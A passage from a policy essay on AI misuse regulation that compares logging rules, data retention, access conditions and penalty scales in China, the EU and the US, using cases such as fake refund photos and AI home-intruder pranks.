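Suppose the tool with 10 million outputs a day has 2 million users, 20,000 of whom together make the 5,000 abusive requests a day. Over 180 days the service would hold 1.8 billion link records, of which 900,000, or one in 2,000, would concern misuse. If investigators traced 1,000 abusers, the service would have recorded 1,980 innocent users for each one traced.

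The ratio for real services appears to be far higher. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, which excludes national security requests, shows that the company disclosed information on at most 392 accounts in the second half of 2025. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, or roughly 2 million for each account disclosed. Many of those accounts probably belonged to suspects in crimes unrelated to misusing AI. Anthropic received only 22 government requests for data in the same period and provided data in response to nine, according to its *Government Requests Report*.

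These counts understate the effect of keeping records, because companies also use the records to close accounts without involving a government, and some people behave better when they know a record exists. Requests to OpenAI rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 a year later and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page and earlier reports.

An unread record of 200 bytes does an innocent user little harm unless it leaks, so a drafter should weigh the risk of a leak against the misuse the record prevents. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a leak each year, and a leak would do $5 of harm to each of the 2 million users if it revealed only link records, or $200 if it revealed their conversations. The expected harm would be $100,000 a year for link records and $4 million for full storage. If link records prevented a tenth of the abusive requests, and each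 request did $10 of harm, they would save about $1.8 million a year and be well worth keeping. If full storage prevented another twentieth, it would save $0.9 million more but cost about $4.3 million more in expected leak harm and disks.

At $500 of harm per request, the earlier figure for intimate images, the same extra twentieth would be worth more than $45 million. That justifies keeping prompts and results for intimate images, though a service can get most of the benefit by storing only the requests its filters flag. All these figures except the one for storage are guesses, but the gap between $10 and $500 is wide enough that the conclusion holds even if they contain large errors.

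### How logging goes wrong

Stored records can be used for purposes the company never planned. The publishers wanted evidence about newspaper articles and obtained an order that also covered conversations about illness and divorce. The digital rights group EFF warns that both police and private litigants eventually seek whatever a company stores. It also matters who can see the records on the company's behalf. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI in a proposed class action, alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on the claim.

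In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. Leaked records from identity checks are more dangerous, because people can change a password but not their face or date of birth. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier that handled appeals over age checks.

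The records also have gaps that determined abusers will use. People who run models at home could ignore a law requiring them to keep logs, and foreign services may ignore requests from abroad. Even with hosted tools, the model's developer often can't identify the user. When a start-up builds an app on someone else's model, the developer's records lead only to the start-up. If only developers had to keep link records, abusers could easily get around the requirement by using a shop's chatbot or a phone mini-program.

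### A proportionate rule for small wrongs

The company that holds the user's account, usually the deployer, should keep the link record. A developer that supplies its model to other businesses should only have to know which business received each output. The link record should contain the content number, the account, the time, the function used and the fingerprint. The service should not have to store prompts or pictures for this purpose, or check identity documents.

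Ninety days is a sensible starting point for keeping logs. The police found Niu in a day, and refund disputes tend to surface within weeks, so most useful requests should arrive in time. Nobody has published figures on how long misuse takes to be discovered, and a regulator should collect them before insisting on China's six months. Six months is easier to defend for files without a visible label, because the user has asked for something riskier. Each period should be both a minimum and a maximum. When someone complains about a particular file, the service should keep that file's record until the dispute ends and delete the rest on schedule.

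Access should become harder as the information becomes more revealing.

| Who asks | What they may learn | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A shop, a platform or any member of the public | Whether the service made this file | They submit the file |
| The service's own abuse team | Which account made it | A complaint or a flag about that file |
| A victim | The account holder's name or contact details | A court order, with notice to the account holder |
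| Police or a regulator | The same | A judge's order about that file |
| Police | Any stored prompts and results | A warrant, for serious offences only |

Nobody on this list may search by subject, so the police couldn't ask for everyone who had requested a picture of a burning hospital. The shop with the durian photograph needs only a yes-or-no answer, since it already has the customer's address. Most cases would end with the abuse team, which can warn the user or close the account without telling anyone who the user is.

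This rule would let some people avoid being identified. A free account may be linked only to a disposable email address, and a cheat who crops the picture and strips its metadata may leave no number to look up. For a false claim worth 160 yuan, it is better to lose some of those cases than to keep transcripts of 2 million people's requests.

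## Setting penalties in proportion to the harm

In October 2025, after an earthquake in Yunnan province, a man surnamed Pan invented a toll of four dead and 24 injured and posted it to get attention. He cooperated with the police, who fined him 300 yuan (about $42), according to a notice from the Zhaotong police. Earlier that year, police had detained a man surnamed Xu for eight days for using AI to write a false story that a celebrity had lost 1 billion yuan gambling, according to *Man detained for using AI to fabricate and spread rumor* (Macau Daily Times, 2025). Pan's rumour could have terrified families near the epicentre, while Xu's was celebrity gossip, so it is hard to see how both penalties can be in proportion to the harm.

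### What counts as proportionate

The EU has the strictest test. Article 49(3) of its Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids criminal penalties that are too severe for the offence. Article 52(1) allows limits on rights such as free expression only if they have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. In recital 14 of the Digital Omnibus, the EU defended its ban on intimate-image systems as proportionate, partly because general tools need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. But the Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, so a Dutch judge sentencing someone for a hoax call would look to Dutch law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

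Article 50 of the Charter forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence, and a harsh administrative fine can count as criminal punishment. If a photographer uses an AI editor at work to undress a client in a picture and publishes the result, a regulator could fine the photographer as a deployer under the AI Act, and a prosecutor could bring charges under national law. Recital 15 states that the rule applies to such overlaps. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed two sets of proceedings if clear rules make them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalty is no harsher than the offence deserves.

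The rule doesn't stop a regulator from also fining the company that provided the editor. Each would be penalized for their own conduct, the photographer for making the picture and the company for leaving out a safeguard.

Article 6 of China's revised law on public security penalties, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), requires a penalty to match the facts, nature and circumstances of the act and the harm it does to society. Article 20 requires a lighter penalty, or none, if the case is minor, the offender has undone the damage or the victim has forgiven them. Article 22 requires a heavier penalty if the consequences are fairly serious or the police have already punished the person within the past year. Under Gansu province's police guidelines, officers should normally reduce the penalty if a case has both an aggravating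 feature and a ground for reduction.

The American limit is much looser than the EU's. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, but in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court held that a fine is excessive only if it is grossly out of proportion to the offence. The Court ruled that the government could not keep the full $357,144 in cash that a man had tried to take out of the country without declaring it. A fine twice as high as necessary could easily pass this test even if it failed the EU one.

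The clause on excessive fines doesn't apply to damages in private lawsuits, which face separate limits. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss, although courts may go higher when a very bad act causes a small loss. For a $20 refund, nine times the loss is $180, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. Where a statute sets the damages, courts apply a 1919 test and ask only whether the sum is wholly out of proportion and obviously unreasonable.

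### The penalty scales

| System | Who faces the penalty | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | User | Deliberately spreading rumours or false reports of emergencies | 5–10 days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases, up to 5 days or up to 1,000 yuan |
| China | User | Fraud too small to be a crime | 5–10 days or up to 2,000 yuan; in more serious cases, 10–15 days, with an optional fine of up to 3,000 yuan |
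| China | User | Deceiving people under someone else's identity | Up to 5 days or up to 1,000 yuan; in more serious cases, 5–10 days, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| China | Company | Failing to stop banned content | Up to 2 million yuan in severe cases; up to 10 million yuan in the worst |
| EU | Provider or deployer | Breaking a ban in Article 5 of the AI Act | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
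| EU | Provider or deployer | Failing to mark or disclose AI content | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US | Platform | Failing to remove an intimate image within 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| US | Anyone who infringes copyright | Copying a protected work | $750–$30,000 per work; up to $150,000 if deliberate |

Reports from before 2026, including Newsgd's, cite Article 25 of the Chinese law and a maximum fine of 500 yuan for rumours. The offence is now in Article 29, with a maximum fine of 1,000 yuan and the same detention periods. The Chinese text of the revised law also added disasters to the subjects of false reports it covers.

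China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The maximum fine for failing to stop banned content rose twentyfold, from 500,000 yuan to 10 million (about $1.4 million), according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In severe cases that don't reach that maximum, regulators can also shut down an app or website, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. CMS puts the new fines for general breaches of security duties at 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. A new Article 73 extends the usual grounds for leniency to companies, Huanqiu (2026) reported.

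Regulators can also penalise an AI company for its chatbot's answers. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the internet regulator in Chongqing penalised the operator of an AI platform whose chat function had produced banned material. The operator had no proper system for moderating content.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps a large company's fine at a fixed sum or a share of its turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is whichever is lower, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for failing to mark AI content, rather than €15 million. Read literally, the rule would set the cap at zero for a new company with no turnover in the previous year, so regulators would have to use warnings and orders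 against such a company.

The Digital Omnibus extended the lower caps to slightly larger firms, called small mid-caps, but not for breaches of Article 5. A small firm with a turnover of €45 million that breaks the ban on intimate-image systems faces a maximum fine of €3.15 million. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million, the maximum is €35 million, more than half its turnover. Regulators don't have to impose the maximum, and under Article 99 they must consider the firm's size, the harm and whether the breach was intentional. But the jump in the maximum fine is hard to justify by harm, and lawmakers could remove it by giving small mid-caps the lower cap for Article 5 as well.

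### How sums per violation grow

The American penalty of up to $53,088 per violation applies only to platforms, according to Orrick. If a platform fails to remove 100 images and each one counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is about $5.3 million. Under federal law, each day of a continuing failure can also count as a separate violation, so ten days would bring the maximum to about $53 million.

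Copyright damages grow differently, because the law counts works rather than copies.

| Number of pictures | Intimate images a platform failed to remove, counted separately | Pictures that all copy one work | Pictures that each copy a different work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $53,088 | $750–$30,000 | $750–$30,000 |
| 10 | Up to $530,880 | $750–$30,000 | $7,500–$300,000 |
| 100 | Up to $5,308,800 | $750–$30,000 | $75,000–$3,000,000 |

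The $5.3 million is less extreme than it looks if enforcement is rare. If the FTC penalised one failure in a hundred, the expected penalty would be about $531 an image, close to the $500 of harm assumed earlier for a day's delay in removing an intimate image. For a fake picture of a flooded car park that does $10 of harm, the same expected penalty would be 53 times too high, so Congress shouldn't extend the penalty to ordinary fakes.

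Courts must also consider the company's blame, its record and its ability to pay. Statutory copyright damages are less flexible, because a court normally can't go below $750 a work, or $200 if the infringer had no reason to know the use was infringing. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld $222,000 in damages against a Minnesota woman who had shared 24 songs online. Someone who posts 30 AI pictures for fun, each copied from a different cartoon, could owe at least $22,500, even if the copyright owners lost nothing.

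### Three acts in three systems

The table shows the most likely result in each system. The Chinese outcome for the avatar and the American outcome for the intruder come from real cases.

| Act | China | EU | United States | Who usually goes free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored photo for one $20 refund | User: a fine, short detention or nothing | User: national fraud law, if anyone complains | User: a minor criminal charge, rarely brought | The maker of the image editor |
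| AI avatar of a politician selling goods | Seller: detained | Seller: a fine if the avatar was undisclosed | Seller: sued by the politician | The maker of the avatar tool |
| Faked intruder that brings out the police | User: possible detention or fine | User: a warning | User: charged, then let off after paying $1,000 | The maker of the image filter |

In China, a single false refund claim for 160 yuan falls under the rule on small frauds. The police must return the money to the seller, and can let the user off if the case is minor or the seller forgives them. Repeated claims can become a crime, which is why the Hunan man with more than 100 orders went to court. National guidance sets the threshold for criminal fraud between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan, depending on the province, so a user claiming 160 yuan each time could reach the lowest threshold with the nineteenth claim.

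The EU's AI Act doesn't cover a private customer who uses an AI image editor to fake a photograph for a refund claim. National fraud law does, but German prosecutors, for example, normally pursue a fraud over a trivial sum only if the victim complains or there is a special public interest. The company that sells the editor would face a fine only for its own breach, such as failing to mark the picture as AI-generated.

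A man in Cicero, New York, used a similar photograph to try to deceive the police rather than a shop. He claimed that ice from a patrol car had damaged his own car, but his photograph still carried Meta's AI watermark, and camera footage showed no build-up of ice on the patrol car. He admitted that the claim was false, and police charged him with falsely reporting an incident, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026). An online shop with the same evidence would probably just refuse the refund. Meta had already done the most useful thing a developer could do here by watermarking the image, so there was no reason to sanction it.

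In Datong, in northern China, a livestream seller surnamed Xing promoted goods using an AI avatar of Cheng Li-wun, who chairs Taiwan's Kuomintang party. Cheng had visited the mainland in April 2026, and Xing wanted to profit from the publicity. Police put him in administrative detention for impersonating someone to deceive people, according to Global Times' *Man detained for using AI-generated image of KMT chairwoman Cheng* (2026). The notice named nobody else and didn't give the length of his detention, but the ordinary rule on using another person's identity allows at most ten days.

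Companies that did much the same have paid money instead. Regulators in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains for using AI to imitate the businessman Yu Donglai, and Douyin banned more than 1,000 accounts, according to OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025) reports that a Beijing company received administrative penalties under advertising law for using a fake video of a state television host to sell fish oil. That advertisement made false medical claims, so it was arguably worse than the stream for which Xing, an individual seller, lost his liberty.

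In the EU, Xing would be a deployer because he used the avatar for business. He would have to disclose that it was AI-generated, and could be fined if he didn't. The maximum fine for a sole trader with a turnover of €40,000 would be €1,200. National law can be much harsher. In France, publishing an undisclosed deepfake of someone online without their consent can bring two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. A clear notice would satisfy both rules, but the politician could still sue over the use of her face.

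An American politician could sue under state law, such as California's statute on commercial use of a likeness, which provides at least $750 plus the seller's profits. If the politician held public office, the FTC might also use its rule against posing as a government officer, which carries the same $53,088 maximum per violation. That rule probably doesn't cover an opposition leader with no government post.

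In autumn 2025, people on social media started adding an AI-generated stranger to photographs of their homes and sending the pictures to relatives. In October, a woman in North Bethesda, Maryland, sent one to her husband, who called the emergency services. TechSpot reported that police sent eight cars with sirens on and that the husband sped home through intersections. Prosecutors charged the woman with two offences involving false statements, and she was released on a $10,000 bond. In August 2026, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges once she donated $1,000 to the county police, according to WCBM's *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police after fake home invasion* (2026).

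Dutch children played the same trick on their parents. It led to dozens of police call-outs and at least two helicopter searches, and police posted a warning on TikTok, according to the AI Incident Database's *Purportedly AI-Generated Home Intruder Videos Allegedly Prompt Dozens of Dutch Police Call-Outs*. Irish police asked people to stop after false emergency calls and severe alarm among elderly victims, Cork Beo's *Gardai issue urgent appeal on creepy viral AI-generated home invasion 'prank'* (2025) reported. Dorset Police in England also warned the public after responding to a false call, according to NDTV's *All About "AI Homeless Man Prank" As US, UK Police Issue Warnings*.

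In China, the prank also wasted police time and may have broken the law, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025). The rule on false reports covers people who disturb public order on purpose. Someone who lies to a spouse may not have meant to disturb public order, even if the spouse believes the lie and calls the police.

The Maryland outcome was about right. The family knew at once who had sent the picture, so the chance of finding the sender was close to 100% and the penalty only had to cover the harm and the cost of the response. Eight cars and their crews might cost roughly $1,000 for an hour. A helicopter search costs more, but charging a child for it makes little sense. Changing an effect that adds a stranger to a living room with one tap is probably easier than changing the behavior of thousands of teenagers. The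 effect's maker should have to mark the results prominently or withdraw the effect once the police report the problem.

A direct lie to the police is worse than a prank on a relative. According to the AI Incident Database, a Florida woman was found guilty after she used an AI image to support a false report of a sexual attack. Her report could have led to the arrest of an innocent person.

### Where each system gets it wrong

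China punishes users too harshly for single posts. Under Article 26, someone who disrupts a hospital so that doctors can't work normally gets a warning or a fine of up to 500 yuan, unless the case is fairly serious. Someone who posts about a fake fire at the same hospital faces at least five days' detention, unless the police consider the case minor. The detention range is the same as for an ordinary assault.

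The procedural protections are also weak for such a severe sanction. An adult has a right to request a hearing before a fine of 4,000 yuan or more, but not before ten days in detention, unless the police think one is necessary. Someone who appeals can sometimes ask the police to postpone the detention, but the police can refuse.

Supporters of the law respond that detention works on people who have no money, and that the police can reduce a penalty when the case is minor, as they did for Pan. China Daily also points out that the revised law seals the records of minor offences, so a short detention shouldn't follow someone for life. Sealing records protects people less in rumour cases, because the police often publish the person's surname and town and the details of the case.

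The best defence of detention is that the fines are too low to deter people who post rumours for money, but lawmakers can raise the fines. With a 10% chance of being caught, a fine of 1,000 yuan deters only people who expect to gain less than 100 yuan. Article 27 of the same law already fines people who organise exam cheating one to five times their illegal gains, and a similar scale for paid rumours would let the police use detention far less.

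Human Rights in China's *Weekly Brief* criticises the revised law for letting police detain minors in more situations without due process. But the police can't punish children under 14 and must be lenient with those under 18. They also can't normally enforce detention on 14- and 15-year-olds, or on older minors for a first violation. If they want to do so in a serious case, the child and their guardian can demand a hearing. *Rebalancing education and punishment* (Sun, 2026) explains that the revision also links these cases to compulsory corrective education. Under these rules, most children who fake an intruder should avoid detention, though the exceptions for "serious" cases leave the police a lot of discretion.

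The maximum fine is low for large Chinese companies. A company with annual revenue of 100 billion yuan would pay at most 0.01% of it. The threat of closing the app matters more than the fine, as regulators would point out, but closure is too drastic for most minor offenses to be a very credible threat.

The EU's large fines don't reach the people who commit most low-stakes misuse, because the AI Act exempts private users. The national laws that do apply to them vary by country. The Act's defenders can reply that it regulates products and businesses, and that fraud and hoax calls were already illegal. That is a good answer for refund fraud and false alarms. It is weaker for a fake flood picture posted for fun, which is illegal in only some member states, though a harmless joke may not need a penalty at all.

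The maximum fines are far above anything a low-stakes case would justify. At €20 of harm per case, it would take 750,000 cases to reach €15 million. A maximum is only a limit and must be high enough to worry the largest companies, but a small business has to plan without knowing what it would pay. The Commission could help by publishing typical fines for common breaches, such as an undisclosed avatar in an advertisement.

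The United States is harsh where a statute sets an amount owed for each violation or work, and lenient almost everywhere else. A platform can face millions of dollars in liability over 100 images, and a fan can owe thousands for copying cartoons, but someone who posts a fake hospital fire will probably owe nothing. Many Americans would defend the lenient treatment of the fake fire on free-speech grounds, and that defence is strong when nobody has lost anything. Supporters of statutory damages argue that copyright owners often can't prove their losses and that few infringers are caught. Those arguments justify awards above the loss, but not the same minimum for a hobbyist and a business.

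Penalties for each violation also give a regulator a strong bargaining position. A large platform can dispute the number of violations, while a small forum may have to settle even if the claim is unfair. Congress could keep the penalty per image but cap the total based on turnover, as the EU does.

### A graded scale of sanctions

A fairer scale would start with a warning and use prosecution only for the worst cases.

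| Step | User | Company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Correct or delete the post | Fix the fault by a set date | A tenant without a lawyer who unknowingly cites an invented case |
| 2. Restriction | Lose reach, selling rights or the account for a time | Remove or mark the function that people abuse | Dong, who believed Doubao's story but posted it for money; Xu's gambling story; the Dutch children |
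| 3. Repayment | Return the money or pay for the call-out | Pay for harm done after the deadline | The Maryland prank; a single false refund claim |
| 4. Fine | One to five times the gain, with a modest fixed sum if there was none | A multiple of the gain, capped as a share of turnover | Xing's avatar; the Quanzhou company |
| 5. Prosecution | Trial, with prison as the last resort | Trial of the people who built or promoted a tool for the wrong | The Hunan refund series; the Shaoxing fire videos |

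A careless user should start at step 1, and one who knew the content was false at step 2. The case should move up a step for each of these reasons:

- Someone lost money, wasted an emergency response or faced real danger, or this was likely.
- The user made money from it. If the gain is simply the victim's loss, as in a refund claim, it counts once.
- The user borrowed a real person's identity or lied directly to the police or a court.
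- The user did it repeatedly, got around a safeguard or tried to hide the evidence.

An organised business built on the misuse should go straight to step 5. A case should move down a step if the user is under 18 or corrected the post before anyone complained.

By this scale, Xing would get a fine rather than detention, because he knew the avatar was false, sold goods with it and used a real person's identity. Pan would move to step 3, because false reports of deaths after an earthquake were likely to send people looking for relatives. If nobody can show a cost, a small fixed payment like the 300 yuan he was fined would be enough. Niu, who faked the hospital fire for amusement, would lose the account temporarily, unless the hospital or the fire service had spent money responding.

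For companies, penalties should start with an order to fix the fault. They should be heavier if the company promoted the misuse, profited specifically from it or ignored clear reports, and lighter if it corrected the fault promptly. Article 99 of the AI Act already lists most of these factors, along with cooperation and steps to reduce the harm.

Nobody should be detained at steps 1 to 4. Detention should require a judge to hold a hearing first, because a person can recover a wrongly paid fine but not ten days in a cell. This would slow Chinese cases, but the police could still have a dangerous rumour taken down at once while the court considers the penalty.

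The number of views shouldn't raise the penalty on its own, because it depends largely on luck and on the platform's algorithm. Using AI or embarrassing an official shouldn't raise it either. In the Singapore case, if the allegations are true, Ye Lin sent one colleague a joke picture of a crocodile, and a reservoir was closed as a result. If he should have expected the colleague to take it seriously, it might be fair to bill him for some of the cost, but a possible ten-year sentence is far out of proportion.
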